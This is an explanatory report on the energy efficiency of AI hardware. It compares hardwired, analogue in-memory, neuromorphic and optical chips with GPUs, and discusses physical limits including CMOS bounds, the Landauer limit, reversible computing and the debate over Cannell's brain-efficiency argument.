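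This reply is reasonable for routine work such as sorting messages or extracting data from documents. It is weaker for programming and other tasks where a better model saves the user time. Demand for an old model on rented GPUs also doesn't prove that anyone would buy a chip hardwired to run only that model, since the buyer, unlike a renter who can leave at any time, would depend on the model staying in use.

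How long it must stay in use depends on the chip's cost advantage. Suppose a GPU remains useful for L months and a hardwired chip produces k times as many tokens per month for each dollar of hardware. The two produce the same total per dollar if the hardwired chip stays in demand for:

L / k months

If a GPU lasts five years, a hardwired chip with a 20-fold advantage needs three months of use, one with a fivefold advantage needs a year, and one with a twofold advantage needs two and a half years. These estimates are somewhat too long, because a GPU's output loses value as cheaper chips appear. They also assume that both chips are in use for the same share of the time, but the hardwired one is harder to keep in use.

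Redesign costs are unlikely to determine whether a popular model gets its own chip. Taalas estimates that training a model costs about 100 times as much as ordering customized chips for it in reasonable volumes. For a small model with few users, finding enough demand to keep the chips busy would be harder than paying for the new chip layers.

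## Can in-memory, analogue and brain-like chips do better?

A chip that keeps a whole model in SRAM still has to read each weight and carry it a short distance to a multiplier. In-memory computing does the multiplication in the memory array instead. Neuromorphic chips save energy differently, by calculating only when a signal arrives. Both ideas are old, and Intel's analogue ETANN chip multiplied in its memory cells in 1989. Engineers have only recently begun to run language models on in-memory and neuromorphic chips, and many of the largest gains they report depend on how they set up the comparison.

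### A crossbar with four weights

An analogue in-memory chip stores weights in a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. *ROMER* (2026), a paper on running language models on such chips, describes cells made of phase-change or resistive memory. The cells hold each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows, and multiply it by the input voltage.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights of 10 and 20, and the second has weights of 30 and 40. The chip stores these as conductances in microsiemens (µS). Each input is a voltage on a horizontal wire, and each neuron has a vertical wire that collects current in microamperes (µA).

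| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, at 0.1 volts | 0.1 × 10 = 1 µA | 0.1 × 30 = 3 µA |
| Input 2, at 0.2 volts | 0.2 × 20 = 4 µA | 0.2 × 40 = 8 µA |
| Total on the vertical wire | 5 µA | 11 µA |

The totals are the two weighted sums. All four multiplications happen at once, and no weight leaves its cell. A crossbar with 512 wires in each direction does 262,144 multiply-accumulates, also in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store each weight in two cells and subtract one current from the other.

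### Converting between analogue and digital

The rest of the chip works with digital numbers, so it needs circuits that turn inputs into voltages and convert the resulting currents back into numbers. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, measured the area of these circuits on a prototype from IBM and the memory maker Micron. The prototype bonds a logic chip to the kind of flash memory used in solid-state drives, which stacks its cells in tiers. The flash cells take up about 0.25 square millimeters, while the converters, input drivers and control circuits take up about 5 square millimeters.

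A larger crossbar does more arithmetic per conversion. With n wires in each direction, it does n² multiply-accumulates but converts only n inputs and n outputs. Each array in the flash prototype does 131,072 multiply-accumulates, or 128 per conversion, with 512 inputs and 512 current measurements. Designers can't enlarge crossbars indefinitely, because voltage drops along the longer wires and distorts the sums.

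The prototype performs up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100 at its 8-bit peak, so the analogue chip is no more energy-efficient at arithmetic than a fully busy GPU. It has an advantage when the GPU has to fetch every weight for a single use. Generating one token with an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 billion operations, or about 0.004 joules at the prototype's efficiency. For a single user, an H100 would use about 0.16 joules just to read the weights from memory, even at 4 bits each. The analogue figure excludes attention, the key-value cache and traffic between chips, so a complete system would have a smaller advantage.

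Flash also makes the prototype unusually dense, at about 5 million weights per square millimeter. A Cerebras wafer holds 1.9 million at 4 bits. Taalas's hardwired HC1 holds 9.8 million but, unlike the prototype, can't take new weights. However, each of the prototype's arrays can use only one tier of cells at a time. Each tier takes 360 nanoseconds, so a pass through all 48 takes at least 17 microseconds.

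### Noise, drift and rewriting

If the 40-microsiemens cell in the example is really at 36, the second neuron's current falls from 11 to 10.2 microamperes, a 7% error. Errors in a long column partly cancel, but they still limit precision. IBM and Micron set each cell to one of 16 levels (4 bits) and measured an effective precision between 3 and 4 bits.

They tested the prototype on an image network with 11 million weights, doing the remaining operations in software. On a task with 10 categories, it classified 95.96% of images correctly, compared with 96.39% for the same network entirely in software. With 100 categories, the gap grew to 3.2 percentage points.

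IBM's 2023 speech chip ran a larger network, with about 45 million phase-change weights spread over five chips. Narayanan and colleagues list an accuracy loss of 0.9% compared with software and an efficiency of 20 trillion operations per joule. The efficiency figure covers only a single crossbar and its converters. More precise readings use more energy. IBM's HERMES, another phase-change chip from 2023, performs 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in its precise one.

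Phase-change cells also drift. Their conductance falls roughly as a power of time:

G(t) = G₀ × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

Here G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after programming. If ν is 0.05, a typical value, conductance falls by 30% between one minute and one day. The chip can scale up its outputs to correct the average decline, but cells drift at different rates, so some error remains.

Rewriting is also slow. To load new weights, IBM and Micron erase a block of flash and then program it cell by cell at high voltage. That is acceptable for weights that stay in place for months, but training changes every weight at each step. The key-value cache also needs frequent writes. *ROMER* describes storing it in crossbars too, but Llama 3 8B adds 65,536 numbers to its cache for every token. At 100 tokens per second, the chip would have to write about 6.6 million conductances per second for each user. Narayanan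 and colleagues instead envisage using crossbars for a model's large fixed layers, which would leave more DRAM free for the cache.

Researchers can make a model more tolerant of noise by retraining it with simulated errors. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier studies of analogue computing for large language models covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

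### Chips that wait for events

A unit in a neuromorphic chip does nothing until a spike arrives, as TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* explains, whereas a GPU multiplies zeros like any other number. If a fraction z of the values entering a layer are zero, an ideal event-driven chip skips the weights attached to them and speeds up by:

1 / (1 − z)

Standard language models produce few zeros. Most recent transformers use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, instead of max(0, value), which outputs zero for every negative sum. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, measured this in a 370-million-weight model designed for low-precision arithmetic. Zeros would have let a chip skip only 10% of the multiply-accumulates, for a speed-up of 1.1 times. Switching to max(0,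 value) raised the share it could skip to 24%.

Their own method learns a threshold for each matrix during training and sets all smaller values to zero. The strongest setting would let a chip skip 80% of the work, but it lowered the average score on reasoning tests from 41.9% to 39.7%. A milder setting would let the chip skip 70%, with an average score of 41.2%. GPUs can't easily exploit these zeros, because their threads run in step and their memory delivers data in long contiguous blocks.

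Spiking networks can also lose their energy advantage by sending too many spikes. Many represent a number by a series of spikes, so a more accurate answer takes more spikes. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) reports that energy use rises as the calculation continues and eventually approaches that of a conventional network. Stopping early saves energy but may reduce accuracy.

Sparse activity brought a more modest gain in a test on an FPGA card. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) describes a language model that reads only the weights and cache entries it needs. Skipping the rest made generation with short contexts 35.5% faster and cut the card's estimated energy use by 27.6%.

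### Arithmetic in DRAM and with light

Memory chips can also compute with digital arithmetic units. A DRAM chip contains many banks of cells that share the same pins, so only one bank can send data to the processor at a time. If each of 16 banks had its own arithmetic unit and could send it data as fast as the pins carry data for the whole chip, the usable bandwidth would rise 16-fold. Samsung and SK Hynix have built DRAM chips of this kind. Other designs put the arithmetic on a separate layer of silicon under a stack of DRAM.

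These chips are digital, so noise and drift don't spoil their results. But factories optimize DRAM processes for dense storage, which makes the logic slow and bulky, and every arithmetic unit takes space from memory. The software also has to place numbers that are used together in the same bank. The approach therefore suits decoding, which needs little arithmetic per byte, better than prefill or training. Patel and Singh consider using these chips alongside GPUs the most promising near-term response to the memory wall.

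In optical computing, a modulator dims a beam of light to multiply its brightness by a weight, and a detector adds up the beams that reach it. The multiplication takes very little energy. However, there is no dense optical memory, so the weights stay in electronic memory and the chip has to convert each one into a modulator setting. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by one vector takes n² settings. When a model decodes for one user, the chip therefore needs a conversion for every multiplication and reads as much memory as a GPU. Keeping the weights in place would avoid this, but it would require a separate modulator for every weight, and modulators are far larger than memory cells.

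### NorthPole's lead over GPUs

IBM's NorthPole is inspired by the brain, but it is a digital chip. Its 256 cores each have their own memory, for a total of 192 megabytes of SRAM. NAND Research (2023) reports IBM's finding that NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's V100 at recognizing images and five times as efficient as the H100. The 25-fold result was for ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million weights, and was measured in images per joule, according to TechRadar. IBM chose the V100, which dates from 2017, because both chips use 12-nanometer manufacturing. That comparison is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of architecture, but a buyer in 2023 would have cared more about the fivefold lead over the H100.

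NorthPole's best-known language-model result comes from Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*. They ran a 3-billion-weight model on 16 NorthPole cards and measured several GPUs running the same model.

| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 0.99 | 42.2 |
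| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 |

The paper's main claim is that NorthPole is 73 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but that figure compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. NorthPole is about nine times as efficient as an H100 serving 16 users. It is only 2.2 times as efficient as the L4, a low-power GPU, but answers each user 47 times as fast. None of the GPUs matched NorthPole on both speed and efficiency.

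Other conditions also favored NorthPole. It used 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, the values that pass between layers. IBM could not measure how GPU power changed with the number of users, so it used a single power figure for each GPU, which may have made the GPUs look less efficient with few users. The energy figures also cover only the cards, not the rest of the server.

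*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, 2025) describes a later IBM rack that holds 288 cards in 18 servers and draws 30 kilowatts in all. If each card drew 42 watts, as in the earlier test, the cards would account for only 12 of those kilowatts and the rest of the system for the other 18.

The rack can run 18 copies of a 3-billion-weight model or three copies of an 8-billion-weight model. According to *A Scalable NorthPole System*, each user of the larger model receives a token every 2.8 milliseconds. If each copy serves 28 users, the rack produces 30,000 tokens per second at about one joule each. The same calculation gives 0.06 joules per token for the smaller model, so the larger model uses about 17 times as much energy per token even though it is less than three times as large.

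By the roofline model, an H100 using 8-bit numbers could serve 28 users of a similar 8-billion-weight model at up to 285 tokens per second each, using 0.09 joules per token. Even if the H100 reached only a third of that speed and its server doubled the power, each token would take about 0.5 joules. NorthPole would still give each user nearly four times the speed, but it would no longer save energy.

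### Language models on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital neuromorphic research chip with 120 cores that keep their weights in local memory. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put a 370-million-weight model on 24 of these chips. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the model needs almost no multiplication. The model also replaces attention with a fixed-size memory, so its speed stays constant as the text gets longer.

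The system generated 41.5 tokens per second at 0.4 joules per token. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU module for small devices, generated at most 15 tokens per second on transformers of similar size and used at least 0.7 joules per token. The Loihi 2 figures come from tests of all 24 chips but exclude the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

The Loihi 2 model averaged 39.6% on a set of language tests, lower than the 51.1% averaged by Qwen2, one of the transformers on the Jetson. Abreu and colleagues expect that better training would close much of this gap.

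They also compared Loihi 2 with an H100, which generated only 23 tokens per second on a transformer with 370 million weights. The H100's memory bandwidth would allow about 4,500 tokens per second, and in Chen's tests an H100 ran a model over 20 times as large at 62 tokens per second. Software delays therefore probably explain the low figure more than the GPU's design does. When the H100 ran the same model as Loihi 2 to read a 16,000-token prompt, it was 13 times as fast and used about a quarter of the energy.

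The team's first estimate, based on a single Loihi 2 chip, was 0.059 joules per token. The full 24-chip system used seven times as much. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a tenfold energy saving over small GPUs for a language model on Loihi 2. That figure is closer to the single-chip estimate than to the twofold saving on 24 chips.

Richter and colleagues project much larger gains for their sparse version of the model, up to 37 times the speed of the Jetson and a sixteenth of the energy. They calculated these figures from the earlier measurements and did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2. The 37-fold figure is for reading a 500-token prompt, which leaves much of the Jetson idle. In their data, the lead is sixfold for an 8,000-token prompt and about 15-fold for generating text.

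### Claims from simulations and small tasks

Many of the larger claims come from tasks very different from language modelling. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports on an in-memory chip for modelling brain structures, which was compared with Nvidia's A100, a GPU introduced in 2020. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a system that identifies emotions from electrical signals on the scalp in 18 microseconds and reportedly uses 97.5% less energy than standard models. Such sensor tasks suit event-driven chips, so the saving may not carry over to a large network.

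A calculated energy saving can depend heavily on its assumptions. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates energy by counting operations and memory transfers and multiplying each count by an assumed energy per operation or transfer. A chip with all its memory on board will do well in such a calculation, regardless of how much it would cost to fit the model there.

Efficiency figures can also mislead when they exclude the energy used to load weights. One digital in-memory chip from 2026 performs 62.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, but it holds only 131,072 weights, and the figure excludes loading them. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading an 8-bit weight from DRAM takes 40 picojoules, over 1,000 times the 0.03 picojoules the chip needs to multiply and add it. A network too large for the chip would lose the efficiency advantage unless the chip reused each weight many times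 or the system had enough chips to hold all the weights.

Probabilistic hardware uses noisy memory cells to supply the huge quantities of random numbers that some models need. Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues claim in *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) that such a chip would run one of these models over 1,000 times as fast as current data-center chips. They simulated the chip and timed its two main tasks against an A100 and Google's TPU v6e.

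| Task | A100 | TPU v6e | Simulated chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a new sample of neuron states | 41 ms | 3,186 ms | 0.021 ms |
| Update the weights | 14 ms | 3,258 ms | 0.788 ms |

The simulated chip is about 2,000 times as fast as the A100 on the first task but only 18 times as fast on the second. A program that ran both tasks equally often would speed up 68-fold. The TPU results look like a software problem, because each task took the TPU about 500 times as long as reading all 10 gigabytes of the model from memory would.

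The simulated chip would also be hard to build. It holds 5 billion numbers in analogue memory, over 60 times as many as the largest analogue chip that Narayanan and colleagues list. The simulation assumes at least 16 bits of precision per cell, although exact values matter less when the model needs random ones.

### The case for and against

The case for brain-like chips is strongest in devices that must always be on. These devices spend most of their time waiting for input, which suits an event-driven chip. The Speck vision chip draws 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical tasks, so a one-watt-hour battery could run it for between three days and two months. Katti and colleagues expect sensors and robots to be the best near-term market, and point to an insect-sized drone that Intel's Loihi chip steers from camera input.

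They also argue that conventional chips are approaching a limit of around 0.1 picojoules per operation, while the brain can do far more with about 20 watts. The brain proves that very efficient computation is possible, but not that these devices can achieve it.

Sceptics can reply that digital chips keep improving. Katti and colleagues list Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule, 2.7 times the H100's peak. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 10 trillion at 8 bits, which cuts Loihi 2's lead to 1.5 times and matches the supposed limit of 0.1 picojoules per operation. At 4 bits, the B200 uses less energy per operation than that limit.

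Software is another obstacle. Spiking networks are hard to train, and their programming tools are much less developed than those for GPUs. Even Katti and colleagues think data centers are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside GPUs soon, and TechTarget considers the chips unlikely to replace GPUs there.

Nobody has shown that these chips have an advantage at the scale of the largest models. The IBM and Micron prototype holds 25 million weights, and at its density a trillion weights would fill about 250 chips of 800 square millimeters each. The evidence so far therefore favors the sceptics on data centers, but event-driven chips already have a practical use in small sensors.

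### Why the data give no growth rate

The analogue chips that Narayanan and colleagues compare span four years, but they don't form a trend.

| Year | Type of memory | Weights per square millimeter | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | NOR flash | 420,000 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | Phase-change, speech chip | 68,000 | 20 |
| 2023 | Phase-change, HERMES | 29,000 | 9.8 |
| 2025 | Resistive | 4,000 | 20.7 |
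| 2026 | NAND flash | 5,000,000 | 4.2 |

Between the first and last rows, density grew 86% a year and energy efficiency fell 5% a year. If the series had ended in 2025, density would have fallen about 100-fold and efficiency would have quadrupled. The chips differ in memory type, manufacturing process (14 to 65 nanometers) and errors. Measuring a growth rate would require testing several generations of one design on the same network at the same accuracy, with the power of the whole system included. NorthPole has language-model results from both 2024 and 2025, but they come from the same chip, so they can't show how fast the hardware is improving.

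## How much room do physical limits leave?

Physics sets a minimum on the energy a conventional chip uses per operation, and that minimum depends on the technology. Chips made with today's kind of transistor could probably become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. A machine close to the limits of thermodynamics could be thousands of times more efficient still, and a computer that avoids erasing information might have no fixed limit on its efficiency.

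### Switches and wires

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all current chips. They split the energy of one operation into two parts:

E = E(transistors) + E(wires)

E(transistors) = Q × N

E(wires) = C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation. Each switch also charges at least one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per meter, L is its average length and V is the voltage. The ranges below are for 4-bit operations on the best possible CMOS chip.

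| Quantity | Low | High | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier studies of the least energy for a switch |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 | A minimal multiplier with a tenth of its transistors active; all active, plus tenfold overhead |
| Capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | A tenfold improvement; today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the smallest possible transistor width; five times the spacing forecast for 2037 |
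| Voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | The lowest realistic value; an industry forecast |

A given change in voltage matters most because the formula squares it. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving.

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for the transistors and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the wires, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because one of the two energies is often well above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

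They left out leakage from transistors that are off. In a chip the size of the H100, this leakage would draw about 520 watts with an older kind of transistor, but could draw as little as 0.01 watts with FinFETs, which chip makers adopted in the 2010s.

The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit at 16 bits is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The online summary of *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. This range covers about one standard deviation on either side, so the true limit could well lie outside it.

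If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips will reach the central figure after:

ln(207) / ln(1.4) ≈ 16 years

The central figure is 16 years away, in 2038, and the range of 50 to 1,000 gives 12 to 21 years, or 2034 to 2043. At 29% a year, the rate between Nvidia's V100 and B200, reaching the central figure would take 21 years. The date therefore depends about as much on the growth rate as on the limit. Progress could also stop earlier if transistors stop shrinking.

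### Where architecture enters the estimate

Heat per switch, capacitance and voltage depend mainly on how manufacturers make transistors and wires. The number of switches and the length of the wires also depend on the chip's design.

An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. Specialized chips can reduce this tenfold overhead but are less flexible. The low end of the range for N assumes a chip with almost no overhead.

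The wire lengths are a bigger problem because they include only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. At the limit, a 16-bit operation would take 3.4 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). Fetching a 16-bit weight from DRAM takes about 80,000 femtojoules today. Unless memory improves too, a chip would have to use each weight about 23,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch.

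By the estimates given earlier, reading the weights uses over 99% of the energy when an H100 generates text for one user. Making the arithmetic 207 times as efficient would therefore save less than 0.4% of the total. Keeping the weights on the chip could save far more.

The model also assumes a digital chip that has separate memory and logic and loses the energy of each signal as heat, so it doesn't cover in-memory, analogue, optical or reversible computers. The 207-fold figure is thus optimistic for a complete system built like today's, but another kind of machine could exceed it.

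### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified a more general limit in 1961. A bit with an unknown value can be in either of two states. After a computer erases it, the bit is always 0, so the number of possible states has halved. That lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means the computer must release heat of at least:

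E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, this is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A machine can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. *All you need is Tofolli gates* (Cook, 2026) points out that this limit applies however the machine stores the bits.

The limit is also an average, and a single erasure can release more heat. Physics World reports simulations in which the most wasteful erasure of an ordinary bit released about four times the limit. For a quantum bit, about one erasure in a thousand involved tunnelling through an energy barrier and could release over 30 times the limit. Such bursts might damage a very small device even if its average heat output were low.

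### How many bits an operation erases

To turn the Landauer limit into operations per joule, one has to know how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, makes the conversion for 8-bit numbers:

1. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits.
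2. Intermediate steps lose a few more, for a total of about 10.
3. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Current chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

At 40% a year, that would take 44 years.

Counting the bits lost in a multiplier's logic gates suggests that ten bits is too few for an ordinary circuit. The 4-bit multiplier in the CMOS study has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. An AND gate turns two bits into one and a full adder turns three into two, so each loses one bit. A half adder has two inputs and two outputs, so this simple count treats it as losing none. The multiplier therefore loses 24 bits in total. The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates and 48 full adders, which lose 112 bits.

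With 112 erasures per operation, the limit falls to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, or 5.5 orders of magnitude above current chips. A circuit could get closer to ten erasures only if it kept its intermediate results and later undid them, which is a form of reversible computing. Forethought presents its figure as a rough limit for computing that isn't reversible, so the figure is probably about ten times too high. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the lower limit only about seven years sooner.

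The gate count also helps explain why the CMOS limit is so much lower. Erasing 24 bits takes at least 6.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the central CMOS estimate for a 4-bit operation is about 3,000 times as high. A factor of 60 comes from the extra energy that makes each switch reliable. Another factor of 12 comes from switching 300 transistors to erase 24 bits, and the wires account for most of the rest.

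### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could come from inputs of 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes the first two of its three inputs through unchanged and flips the third if those two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and the gate loses no information. Engineers could build any logic circuit from such gates.

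The extra outputs pile up as the computation proceeds, and erasing them would dissipate the energy saved by not erasing bits earlier. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 how to avoid erasing them. The computer works out the answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs the computation backward to return every other bit to its starting value. This takes roughly twice as many steps, as well as memory for the intermediate results.

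The circuits must also recover the energy in their signals. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to its power supply and loses an energy of about CV² as heat each time it charges and discharges the wire, where C now stands for the capacitance of the whole wire. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually. If the wire has resistance R and the voltage rises over a time t much longer than RC, charging it loses about:

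(RC / t) × CV²

In reversible computing, taking ten times as long over each operation cuts the energy lost to a tenth, and there is no lower limit in principle. But a buyer would then need ten times as many chips for the same output. Reversible computing therefore suits a world where chips are cheap and energy is expensive, which is the opposite of today's.

Reversible computing also faces practical obstacles. An ordinary chip removes noise by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. In a reversible chip, errors build up until the chip spends energy correcting them. Ho and colleagues add that adiabatic designs would require substantial changes to control differences in signal arrival times. Michael Frank, one of the few researchers who specialize in the field, has written that a lot of work remains before anyone can show that these ideas are practical.

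### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, accepts that reversible computers could do better but considers them a distant prospect. Among conventional machines, he argues, the brain is already close to the best possible use of about 10 watts. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize in 2023 for checking this work, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* includes Cannell's own summary. With the numbers he uses, the argument goes as follows:

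1. The smallest practical parts of a computer, both switches and pieces of wire, are a few nanometers across.
2. To hold a bit reliably despite thermal noise, such a part needs up to 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This is about 40 times kT, and a conventional machine loses all of it at each step.
3. A wire is a row of these parts, each of which copies the bit to the next. Sending a bit one millimeter therefore costs about 100 femtojoules, or 10 at the lowest workable voltage.
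4. The brain has about a billion meters of wiring, which carries around 10 bits per second. By step 3, this takes 0.1 to 1 watt.
5. The arithmetic in the synapses, the connections between neurons, takes a similar amount. The brain therefore can't be much more than ten times as efficient as it is.

Step 5 depends on treating a synapse as an analogue multiplier. If a signal consists of N charged particles, their number varies randomly by about √N. Distinguishing 2ᵇ levels, for a precision of b bits, then takes about 2²ᵇ particles, or 65,536 at 8 bits.

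A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, so the brain only has to move signals between neurons. A conventional processor also moves the weights, which are thousands of times as numerous as the signals. Cannell therefore expects efficient AI hardware to become brain-like, with memory and arithmetic in the same place.

That last step is weaker than the rest, even if the brain is as efficient as he claims. A GPU can spread the energy used to move a weight over hundreds of users, which a brain can't do. The in-memory chips from the previous section would also meet his condition while running the same networks as a GPU, without otherwise resembling a brain.

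### What it costs to move and erase a bit

The physicist Steven Byrnes rejects step 3. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he argues that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, all the data on Earth travel around the Sun every year for essentially no energy. On a wire 0.1 millimeters long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so the wire doesn't copy the bit from one piece to the next and has no series of copies to erase.

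Byrnes attributes the losses in real chips to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a readable bit at about 0.7 millivolts. Designers use the higher voltage for both. Because energy rises with the square of voltage, wires lose about 500,000 times as much energy as they need to (500/0.7, squared).

This also explains why Cannell's figure is close to what real chips use. A typical wire has a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads per millimeter. Charging one millimeter to half a volt and discharging it loses 50 femtojoules, or 25 for each change of voltage. A bit differs from the previous one about half the time, so the average is about 12.5 femtojoules per bit. That falls between Cannell's 10 and 100, but it results from the transistors' voltage rather than from a law about wires.

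Ege Erdil, one of the three researchers behind the CMOS estimate, suggested testing Cannell's limit on a real cable. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), another critic then did the calculation for 100 meters of coaxial cable. With 1 watt of signal power, the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second and would lose about 0.9 watts as heat. That is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, well under a hundredth of Cannell's claimed minimum. A cable that thick would never fit on a chip, but the example shows that the minimum isn't a general law.

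The energy needed to erase a bit in step 2 is also open to dispute. A forum user called DaemonicSigil simulated the process in *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). A particle represents 0 on one side of an energy barrier and 1 on the other. The barrier has to be high while the computer is storing the bit, but it can come down before the erasure. The simulated device lowers it slowly, recovers most of the energy, and only then pushes the particle to one side. It erased the bit with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ using about 1 kT, compared with about 20 kT in a simulation that left the barrier up.

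Cannell replied that the device that moves the barrier must itself use the same amount of energy. Frank, whose work both sides had cited, later joined the discussion and explained that his higher figure was for conventional chips, which throw the signal's energy away. He wrote that more careful methods can come closer to Landauer's limit but take longer, and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them.

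Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected to the estimate for synapses. Each spike releases thousands of molecules and lets thousands of ions through a membrane, which the cell then spends energy pumping back. He doubted that this could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and adjusts its weight, and that analogue precision requires many particles. But a digital circuit doesn't have that requirement. The 8-bit multiplier counted earlier erases 112 bits, which takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, while 65,536 particles at a tenth of an electronvolt each take about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

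Gietelink Oldenziel gave the prize to Byrnes, Erdil, DaemonicSigil and a fourth critic. He had been sympathetic to Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical." But he isn't an expert, and he judged whether the arguments were new and substantial rather than who was right.

The critics have the better case on fundamental limits, but this changes little for conventional chips. Cannell's 1 electronvolt per bit is almost exactly in the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use for a transistor switch. Byrnes doesn't expect low-voltage wires soon, since they would need a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or an entirely new kind of switch. Both sides' reasoning is therefore compatible with a limit of a few hundred times today's efficiency for conventional chips.

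### When energy efficiency matters

Energy efficiency need not determine how fast AI progresses. In the prize discussion, Byrnes pointed out that if an AI as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. At 10 watts for the brain and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the AI would cost $1 an hour to power. Cannell agreed with much of this but made an exception for robots, which must carry their own power supply. He also noted that if each AI used 20 kilowatts, the world's power supply of about 5 terawatts would support only 250 million of them. Even so, he considered GPU production by far the tighter limit at the time.

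The price of an H100 supports Byrnes's point. Ho and colleagues put the chip at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Free electricity would therefore reduce the total by only 9%, whereas a free chip would reduce it 11-fold.

Electricity's share of computing costs should grow slowly while efficiency keeps improving. Performance per dollar has been rising by 49% a year and energy efficiency by 40%, so the cost of electricity relative to the chip rises by about 6% a year. At those rates, electricity would go from 10% of the chip's price to about 27% after 16 years, when efficiency reaches the central estimate of the CMOS limit. If efficiency then stopped improving while performance per dollar kept rising at the same rate, electricity would cost as much as the chip about three years later.

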